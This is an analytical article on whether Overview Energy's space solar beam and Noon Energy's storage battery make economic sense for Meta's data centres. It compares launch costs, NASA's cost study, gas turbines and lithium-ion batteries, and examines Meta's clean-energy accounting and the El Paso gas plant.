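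Arena Magazine put the price of a place on a shared Falcon 9 flight at about $6,500 per kilogram in December 2025. That price covers only low Earth orbit. It had risen from a low of $5,000, even though reusable rockets have cut SpaceX's own launch costs. Berte told the magazine that Overview could be profitable at $1,000 per kilogram "to orbit", but did not specify which orbit.

In April 2026, Berte said that launch already cost about $1,000 per kilogram, according to SpaceNews' *Overview Energy wins Air Force contract to study space-based solar power*. That cannot be the price of a shared flight, so he may have meant SpaceX's own costs or the price per kilogram of filling a large rocket. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* uses roughly $1,500 as today's cost. If launch were already at Overview's break-even price, the company would not need to wait for Starship, SpaceX's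 larger and fully reusable rocket.

Overview has not published a mass for its satellites, but Berte expects the first one in geosynchronous orbit to weigh about twice as much as a large communications satellite. The table assumes 12 tonnes each and uses two estimates of how many satellites a gigawatt of electricity would take: 2,000 if every photon hits a panel, and 5,800 with more realistic losses. The bottom row uses the lighter of two microwave designs that NASA studied.

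| Mass per kW of electricity delivered | Basis | Launch at $6,500/kg | Launch at $1,000/kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 kg | 5,800 satellites of 12 tonnes (assumed) | $455,000 | $70,000 |
| 24 kg | 2,000 satellites of 12 tonnes (assumed) | $156,000 | $24,000 |
| 3 kg | NASA's lighter design | $19,500 | $3,000 |

These figures cover launch to low orbit. Moving the satellites up to geosynchronous orbit would cost extra, as would building them.

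If Overview sold power for 18 hours a day, the middle of Berte's range, at the 11 cents per kilowatt-hour that nightly lithium-ion storage costs in the United States, each kilowatt would earn about $700 a year. That would be enough to pay for $7,000 of capital at 10% a year. If half of that went to launch at $1,000 per kilogram, the satellites could weigh no more than 3.5 kg per kilowatt.

Even with the more favourable count of 2,000 satellites, each would then have to weigh 1.75 tonnes instead of 12. Spread over two football fields, that is about 160 grams per square metre, including the lasers and radiators, or roughly the weight of two layers of office paper. If the mass stayed at 12 tonnes, launch would have to cost about $150 per kilogram. Overview may well make later satellites much lighter than its first, but Berte's $1,000 per kilogram is hard to reconcile with anything near the first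 one's expected mass unless buyers pay far more than 11 cents.

Some customers might pay high prices for electricity. A 2007 Pentagon study assumed that the military would pay $1 or more per kWh at remote bases, according to SpaceNews. At $1 per kWh, even a satellite used only at night could support $44,000 of capital per kilowatt. That would cover the $24,000 launch cost in the table and leave $20,000 to build the satellite.

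### NASA's cost study

NASA (2024) gives the most detailed public estimate of what space solar power would cost. Its two microwave designs would start operating in 2050. Electricity would cost 61 cents per kWh from the design with movable reflectors and $1.59 per kWh from the simpler flat one, compared with 2–5 cents for renewable power on the ground by then.

Launch accounts for 71% of the cost of the reflector design and 77% of the cost of the other. NASA assumed a Starship launch price to low orbit of $100 million for 100 tonnes, or $1,000 per kilogram, with a 15% bulk discount. Each Starship carrying hardware to geostationary orbit would need another 12 launches to refuel it.

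Rodgers, Sotudeh and colleagues (2024), in *Space Based Solar Power Study*, list the launches for assembling the reflector design: 59 with hardware and 708 with fuel, to deliver 5.9 million kg. This makes it possible to work out the price for the higher orbit:

- launches: 59 + 708 = 767
- cost after the discount: 767 × $85 million = $65 billion
- price per kilogram delivered: $65 billion ÷ 5.9 million kg = about $11,000

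A launch cost of $1,000 per kilogram can therefore become $11,000 per kilogram by the time the hardware reaches its working orbit. Electric thrusters would avoid most of the increase because they use far less propellant. NASA estimates that they add 17.2% to the mass and cost of the hardware. They seem the obvious choice for Overview's satellites, which would have large solar arrays to power them, although the climb would be slow.

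John Mankins, who led an earlier NASA study of space solar power, told SpaceNews that the assumptions were, together, "the worst possible of the worst possible cases from years ago". He considered a launch cost of $1,000 per kilogram too pessimistic for the 2040s and preferred electric thrusters to refuelling. Freethink's *NASA lays out the path to space-based solar power* notes that SpaceX hopes for $200 per kilogram and that the European Space Agency uses $300–500. The National Space Society, which promotes space solar power, also objected to the launch costs.

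NASA had tested more favourable assumptions, separately and together. Changing one at a time brought the cost down to 20 cents at best for the reflector design and 45 cents for the flat one. To compete with power on the ground, the designs needed all of these improvements at once:

- launches at $50 million instead of $100 million
- electric thrusters instead of refuelling flights
- solar cells with 50% efficiency instead of 35%
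- hardware that lasts 15 years instead of 10
- servicing vehicles at $100 million instead of $1 billion, and debris-removal vehicles at $50 million instead of $500 million
- costs that fall faster as factories make more units

Together they reduced the costs to 4 and 8 cents per kWh. Mankins called it "just weird" to use the pessimistic case as the baseline rather than a middle one. He has a point about presentation, since a reader who sees only 61 cents would get too bleak an impression. But NASA also found that its baseline designs would remain uncompetitive even if launch were free, so they need other savings as well as cheap rockets. Removing launch's 71% share from the 61 cents still leaves about 18 cents.

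NASA annualised capital costs at a discount rate of 3%, which makes space solar look cheaper. That rate suits a government study, but investors in an unproven satellite company would want a much higher return.

### How much of this applies to Overview

NASA's study is a first-order assessment of two notional designs, which don't represent every proposal. Overview would avoid several of the costs because it needs no new antennas on the ground and no robots to assemble more than a million modules in orbit. The company also hopes to start selling power with its first few satellites, instead of waiting for a 2 GW structure to be finished.

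Darko Filipi, Overview's co-chief executive, calls existing solar farms a "cheat code" because more than $1 trillion of built assets sit idle at night (Foust, 2026, *Can data centers close the case for space-based solar power?*). At $1.07 per watt, using existing panels saves just over $1,000 per kilowatt, which is small next to the $24,000 it costs to launch 24 kg of satellite at Berte's break-even price.

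Overview's system also has disadvantages compared with a microwave one. Its lasers and panels would probably waste more energy, so it would need more hardware in orbit for each kilowatt on the ground. NASA's designs weigh 3–5 kg per kilowatt, about what Overview would need at $1,000 per kilogram. Clouds would block Overview's beam but not a microwave one, so Overview's income depends on having a solar farm under clear skies to switch to.

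NASA's totals of 61 cents and $1.59 are therefore poor estimates of the cost of Overview's electricity. The calculation for reaching the higher orbit and the finding about free launch are more useful. Overview also has to make satellites cheaply and keep them working for many years. If they lasted 10 years instead of 20, the annual capital payment would rise from 10% to about 15% of their capital cost.

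### Can the beam undercut gas?

Overview's executives say that by the mid-2030s they could sell electricity for less than the gas plants that run when demand is high, according to *This far-out idea could enable solar panels to work at night*. Amory Lovins, a Stanford physicist who co-founded the energy think tank RMI, thinks the technology may work but has "serious doubts the economics do", because other technologies can provide clean power around the clock for much less.

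Both could be right, because power from a peaking plant is unusually expensive. Assume a new gas turbine costs $1,500 per kilowatt, runs for a tenth of the year and burns gas at $4 per million British thermal units. Its electricity would cost about 21 cents per kWh, including 17 cents for the turbine. Overview could undercut that by charging 20 cents, which is still nearly twice the cost of nightly lithium-ion storage.

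The market for peak power is also small. A kilowatt of capacity that sells power at 21 cents per kilowatt-hour for a tenth of the year earns $184, far too little to pay for a satellite. Overview would have to sell the rest of its output at ordinary night-time prices, in competition with batteries. Moving the beam between regions as each reaches its evening peak would help, so Berte's plan to serve California and Europe from the same satellites matters a great deal to the economics.

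Overview admits that its first megawatts will be expensive and is relying on launch prices to fall sharply over the next decade. Some in the space industry expect heavy demand for launches to keep prices high. NASA noted that prices per kilogram had fallen 36% in ten years and could reach about $600 by 2040 at this pace, which is somewhat later than Overview needs. Starship could speed up the decline, but SpaceX will have little reason to pass on its savings while customers are waiting for flights.

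Cheaper launch has changed some minds. Foust reports that Dan Kammen, an energy professor at Johns Hopkins University, used to think space solar would never win because solar panels and batteries were improving so quickly. He now thinks much of that scepticism was probably wrong. John Bucknell, founder of Overview's rival Virtus Solis, says space solar beats nuclear and fossil power when launch costs $200 per kilogram, according to Ex Terra's *Is Space-Based Solar Power Ready for Prime Time?*. Forethought estimates that solar power in orbit matches off-grid power on the ground at $250 per kilogram, but only for electricity used in orbit, without the losses of beaming it down. Both thresholds are far below $1,000, which makes Berte's claim look optimistic.

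### Solar panels, lithium-ion batteries and gas

Meta could buy more panels and lithium-ion batteries instead. Running a 1 GW data centre through a 14-hour night would take 14 GWh of storage. At the American price of $219 per kWh, that would cost $3.1 billion. With a capacity factor of 25% and a battery efficiency of 85%, the data centre would also need 4.4 GW of panels, for $4.7 billion. The total of $7.8 billion works out at about 9 cents per kWh the data centre uses. This system would cover an average day and night but not a week with little sun.

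Other countries pay less. The think tank Ember estimates that solar power with half of each day's output stored costs $76 per MWh, or 7.6 cents per kWh, in markets outside China and the United States. TaiyangNews' *Battery Storage Project Costs In 2025 Dropped To Record Lows Since 2009* gives an average of $57 per MWh for solar-and-storage projects built in 2025, though many of them store only a few hours' output. The investment bank Lazard's 2025 range for American two-hour batteries was higher, at $129–277 per MWh, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Lazard says US energy storage cost reduction in 2025 offsets prior pandemic-driven*.

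Ember considers $76 per MWh cheaper than new gas power, but that may not be true in the United States, where gas is cheap. With gas at the same $4, a large, efficient gas plant that cost $2,500 per kilowatt and ran 90% of the time would produce power for about 6 cents per kWh. The plant's price is an assumption, and prices are rising. TaiyangNews attributes a sharp increase in the cost of thermal power to more expensive equipment and demand from data centres. Doubling the plant's price would raise the cost of its power to 9 cents per kWh, the same as American solar with lithium-ion batteries.

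The table compares the options for ordinary nights and for ten 100-hour lulls a year.

| Use | Option | Cost per delivered kWh | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every night | Lithium-ion | $0.11 | 2025 US price |
| Every night | Noon | $0.12 | $20 target, 50% efficiency |
| Every night | Overview | $0.37 for launch alone | 24 kg per kW, $1,000/kg, 18 hours of sales a day |
| Ten lulls a year | Lithium-ion | $2.24 | 2025 US price |
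| Ten lulls a year | Noon | $0.28 | $20 target, 50% efficiency |
| Ten lulls a year | New gas turbine | $0.19 | $1,500 per kW, gas at $4 |

Lithium-ion batteries can already supply power overnight, and a buyer can get a firm price for them. To match their cost, Overview would have to cut the mass of its satellites several-fold, and launches would have to become much cheaper.

Noon's case is better because lithium-ion is so expensive for covering lulls. Noon's real competitor for that job is the gas turbine, which is cheaper even if Noon reaches its target. For a 1 GW data centre, the 9-cent difference comes to about $90 million a year, or 1 cent for each kWh the site uses. A company that wants to avoid emissions, or can't get a turbine for several years, might pay that. If turbines cost $2,400 per kilowatt instead of $1,500, the two options would cost the same. If Noon's battery cost $100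 per kWh, the difference would be nearly $900 million a year, and Meta would have little reason to order the other 97.5 GWh.

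## How the deals compare with the power Meta already buys

Meta is already buying power from solar farms, nuclear plants and gas generators, the main alternatives to Noon's battery and Overview's beam. Most of these projects are smaller than the 1 GW Meta has reserved from each company, but together they total far more, and several will be running before Noon finishes its first project.

### How much electricity Meta uses

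Meta used 18.4 terawatt-hours (TWh), or 18,400 gigawatt-hours, of electricity in 2024, according to its *2025 Environmental Data Index* (2025). Harder (2026) reported in *Meta rethinks climate goal as AI emissions soar 45%* that Meta's use rose another 35% in 2025. That brought the total to about 24.9 TWh, which is equivalent to a constant draw of 2.8 GW and more than three times what Meta used in 2020.

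Meta plans much larger sites. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, confirmed that the Prometheus data centre in Ohio would exceed 1 GW when it opened in 2026, according to Energy Central's *Meta AI Buildout Needs 2 GW of New Gas-Fired Electricity*. Hyperion, in Louisiana, may reach 5 GW. At a steady 5 GW, it would use 44 TWh a year, nearly 1.8 times what the whole company used in 2025.

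At full size, Noon's battery could cover a fifth of Hyperion's demand for 100 hours. If Overview delivered one gigawatt of electricity for half the hours of the year, it would supply 4.4 TWh, a tenth of what Hyperion would need that year.

### What is due, and when

In April 2026 Meta said it had contracted more than 30 GW of clean and renewable energy and was supporting 7.7 GW of nuclear power. Harder reports that the 30 GW includes nuclear, so the two figures overlap. She also reports that less than half of the 30 GW is generating power so far.

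Some of the nuclear power isn't new. Meta has a 20-year agreement for the output of the existing Clinton plant in Illinois. Meta's *2025 Sustainability Report* (2025) puts the plant's output at 1,121 MW and says the agreement will add 30 MW. Keeping a plant open is valuable to a grid that might otherwise lose it, but other plants must still meet nearly all of a new data centre's demand. The largest new nuclear project is TerraPower's, at up to 2.8 GW, of which the first two reactors would supply 690 MW.

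Since April Meta has also announced at least three solar agreements in Texas, for 582 MW in total:

- 298 MW from Rabbit's Foot, as reported by Proctor (2026), in *Meta Announces PPA With RWE for 298-MW Texas Solar Power Project*
- 140 MW from Palmera, one of eight projects by the developer Zelestra, according to Power Online's *Zelestra Expands US partnership With Meta Through 180 MWdc Palmera Solar PPA* (2026)
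- 144 MW from Starling, according to DiGangi (2026), in *Meta, Apex Clean Energy agree to 144-MW Texas solar PPA*

At a capacity factor of 25%, the three farms together would average about 146 MW.

Gas plants for Meta's sites total at least 6.3 GW, based on Harder's figures and those for El Paso. In Louisiana, the utility Entergy wants to build seven units totaling more than 5,200 MW. A 521 MW project is under construction in Utah, and Ohio regulators have approved a 200 MW plant, though Energy Central counted two plants of that size for Prometheus. The El Paso plant will provide 366 MW, according to Argus Media's *Meta funds El Paso nat gas plant as interim power fix* (2026). If all these plants ran 60% of the time, they would generate 33 TWh a year, a third more than Meta used in 2025.

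The table lists the main sources by date. Information on the earlier solar projects comes from Renewable Watch's *Noon Energy and Meta join forces for 1 GW energy storage* (2026) and Electrek's *A $900M Texas solar mega-farm will power Meta’s data centers* (2025).

| Power due | Source | Capacity | In time for a data centre opening before 2028? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already running | Clinton nuclear plant, Illinois | 1,121 MW | Yes, though it adds little new supply |
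| Mid-2026 | Greyhound A solar, Texas | 240 MW | Yes, by day |
| 2027 | Swenson Ranch and Starling solar, Texas | 744 MW | Yes, by day |
| 2027 | Solar farm in South Carolina | 100 MW | Yes, by day |
| 2027 | El Paso gas plant, Texas | 366 MW | Yes |
| By 2028 | Zelestra's eight solar projects | About 1.1 GW | Some of them, by day |
| 2028 | Noon's first project | 25 MW for 100 hours | Almost certainly not |
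| 2030 at the earliest | Overview | Up to 1 GW | No |
| 2032 at the earliest | TerraPower reactors | Up to 2.8 GW | No |
| No date reported | Gas plants in Utah and Ohio | At least 721 MW | Probably |
| No date reported | Gas units in Louisiana | Over 5,200 MW | Probably not most of them |

The solar farms due in 2026 and 2027 would average about 270 MW, roughly a quarter of what Prometheus alone needs, and none of them is in Ohio. Meta's many other contracts will add to this supply, but a data centre that opens in 2027 will depend on the existing grid or gas at night. Noon's first project could help a little in 2028, while Overview and TerraPower are options for the 2030s.

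Noon's project is still large compared with the storage Meta had before. The 2025 report mentions 100 MW of four-hour batteries in New Mexico, which hold 400 MWh. Noon's first battery would hold six times as much energy but could deliver it only a quarter as fast.

### Why a gigawatt of storage is not a gigawatt of supply

TerraPower's plans show the difference. Each reactor generates a steady 345 MW and stores some of that energy, so the plant can deliver 500 MW for over five hours. Eight of them could supply Meta with 4 GW when demand is high. But they would generate about 2.8 GW on average, and the storage would have to refill before it could provide the extra power again.

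Noon's battery would generate no power of its own. If it discharged fully ten times a year at 50% efficiency, it would deliver 1 TWh and use 2 TWh to recharge. The grid would have an extra gigawatt during lulls but 1 TWh less energy over the year. The next table compares a gigawatt of each source by both measures. It assumes capacity factors of 25% for solar, 65% for gas and 90% for nuclear, and that Overview's beam arrives for half the hours of the year.

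| 1 GW of | Energy added in a year | Available on a cloudy, windless night? |
|---|---|---|
| Noon's storage | −1 TWh | Yes, for about 100 hours if charged |
| Overview's beam | 4.4 TWh | No, unless a clear site can send power |
| Solar | 2.2 TWh | No |
| Gas | 5.7 TWh | Yes |
| Nuclear | 7.9 TWh | Yes |

The estimate in Overview's row is generous, because the 2 GW of light that Berte says Meta has reserved might yield only 430 MW of electricity. In that case, the deal would add 1.9 TWh, less than a gigawatt of ordinary solar panels would generate.

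Together, Noon's 1 GW of storage and Overview's 1 GW of space solar would supply 2 GW only while the battery was charged and the beam was arriving at full strength.

### Does Meta have "24/7 clean power"?

In its April post, Meta wrote that Noon's storage would enable "24/7 clean, reliable power" for its data centres. Taken literally, that requires enough clean electricity on each data centre's own grid in every hour of the year. Meta reports a much easier measure, matching its *annual* electricity use with clean energy purchases, which it has done since 2020.

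To do this, Meta buys and retires a certificate for each megawatt-hour it uses. A certificate represents the environmental benefit of one megawatt-hour of clean generation, and a buyer can own it without receiving the electricity. According to the data index, Meta's certificates may come from the same grid region, market or part of the world, such as the Americas, as the electricity it uses. The index does not mention hourly matching. Meta's 2026 report still refers to annual use, according to 观点新媒体's *Meta因AI建设重新评估2030年净零排放目标 2025年净排放1180万公吨升45%* (2026).

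Suppose a data centre draws a constant 100 MW, or 2,400 MWh a day. A 400 MW solar farm on the same grid also produces 2,400 MWh a day, all of it in ten hours of daylight, and every day is the same:

- yearly match: 2,400 ÷ 2,400 = 100%
- clean energy used as it is generated: 100 MW × 10 hours = 1,000 MWh
- hourly match: 1,000 ÷ 2,400 = 42%

The farm sells its other 1,400 MWh to the grid by day, and the data centre takes 1,400 MWh from the grid at night. If a battery with 85% efficiency stored the surplus, it would return 1,190 MWh and raise the hourly match to 91%. A battery with 50% efficiency would return 700 MWh and raise the match to 71%. To reach 100%, the data centre would need a solar farm of about 440 MW with the 85% battery or 630 MW with the 50% battery, and more to allow for bad weather.

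Meta already matched 100% of its yearly electricity use with clean power before the Noon deal. A company that cared only about that figure would have no reason to buy storage from Noon, so the deal is modest evidence that Meta also values having power at particular hours, whether to reduce emissions or to improve reliability. The battery would deliver clean power only if it were charged with clean power. At 50% efficiency, charging it from a gas plant would double the emissions per kilowatt-hour delivered, compared with using the plant's power directly.

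Counting certificates and similar contracts greatly lowers Meta's reported emissions. Its data centre in Altoona, Iowa, used 1.6 TWh of electricity in 2024. On the location-based measure, which uses the local grid's power plants, that electricity caused about 666,000 tonnes of emissions, but after certificates Meta counted none. *Meta contemplates net-zero timeline reset* (Clancy, 2026) gives company-wide emissions for 2025 as 21.7 million tonnes on the location-based measure and 11.9 million with certificates and similar contracts included.

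Certificates can help pay for new solar and wind farms, and Meta says it prioritises projects that add new capacity. Yearly matching is therefore a reasonable measure of how much clean energy Meta buys, but it doesn't show what powers a data centre at a given hour, such as midnight.

### The gas plant in El Paso

Texas regulators approved the $500 million gas plant for Meta's El Paso data centre on 3 December 2026, according to *Texas PUC approves El Paso Electric's $500M gas plant to serve Meta* (Walton, 2026). Meta will pay all the plant's costs. The plant will have 813 small generators. For its first five years, it will supply only the data centre and will not be connected to the utility's transmission system.

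If the plant is the site's only source of power during those years, the site's hourly match on its own supply will be zero. Under its current rules, Meta could still report the electricity as fully matched. If the plant ran at 80% of capacity, it would generate 2.6 TWh a year, which Meta could cover with certificates from about 1.2 GW of solar farms elsewhere.

In September, Nutall (2026) pointed out in *Meta Announces Large Solar Purchase Agreement in Texas*, an Inside Climate News article, that Meta's newest solar project was less than half the size of this gas plant. The project is presumably Starling, which is 39% of the plant's size. The gap is wider when measured by energy, because Starling would average about 36 MW, a tenth of the gas plant's full output. A week before Nutall's article, Pskowski (2026) reported for the same outlet, in *Texas Electric Utility Only Considered Gas*, that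 the utility had not considered any source other than gas for the $10 billion data centre.

Critics say Meta publicises clean energy while utilities build gas plants for it. Electrek called it a shame that Meta was "going big on gas plants" while signing solar contracts. An El Paso organiser told the Texas Tribune that the data centre's power demand was a "massive step backward" for the utility's sustainability plans. A shareholder proposal published by PRI, *Report or address data center climate goals at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, argues that investors need a clear account of how Meta will reconcile its AI growth with its climate commitments.

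Nutall's comparison was about an ordinary solar farm with a buyer and a completion date. The criticism applies more strongly to the Noon and Overview deals, because Meta has no known obligation to buy from either company. Gas plants will supply several of Meta's new data centres before space solar can, but headlines about a gigawatt of space solar could give readers the impression that the centres will run on it.

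That doesn't show that Meta intended the announcements as a distraction. Meta acknowledges in its 2026 sustainability report that it may turn to gas where utilities can't deliver power quickly enough, and that it is reconsidering its goal of net-zero emissions by 2030. Changemakr Asia's *Why Meta is betting on long-duration energy storage and ‘space solar’* attributes the gas purchases to the need for speed. A company that needs power quickly could sincerely want better options for the 2030s while burning gas in the meantime.

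Meta argues that both technologies are worth supporting now because they are at an early stage. Meta makes the same case for geothermal energy in its 2025 report, saying that a long-term commitment to buy gives a project financial certainty and helps it reach the grid sooner. It has agreed to support up to 150 MW of geothermal power from Sage Geosystems. Google's purchases from Fervo suggest that this approach can work. The argument is weaker for a reservation with no known minimum, but Meta is also helping to pay for Overview's 2028 demonstration, and a few million dollars would matter far more to Overview than to another solar farm.

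The gas plants may also reduce Meta's need for the technologies it says it wants to help. The El Paso plant's initial period ends around 2032, about when Noon or Overview might be ready to supply power at scale, and Walton reports that the plant could later connect to the grid. By then Meta will have paid for much or all of the equipment. Running the plant through a four-day lull in renewable power would cost little more than the fuel, so Noon would have to compete with that cost rather than the full price of a new turbine.
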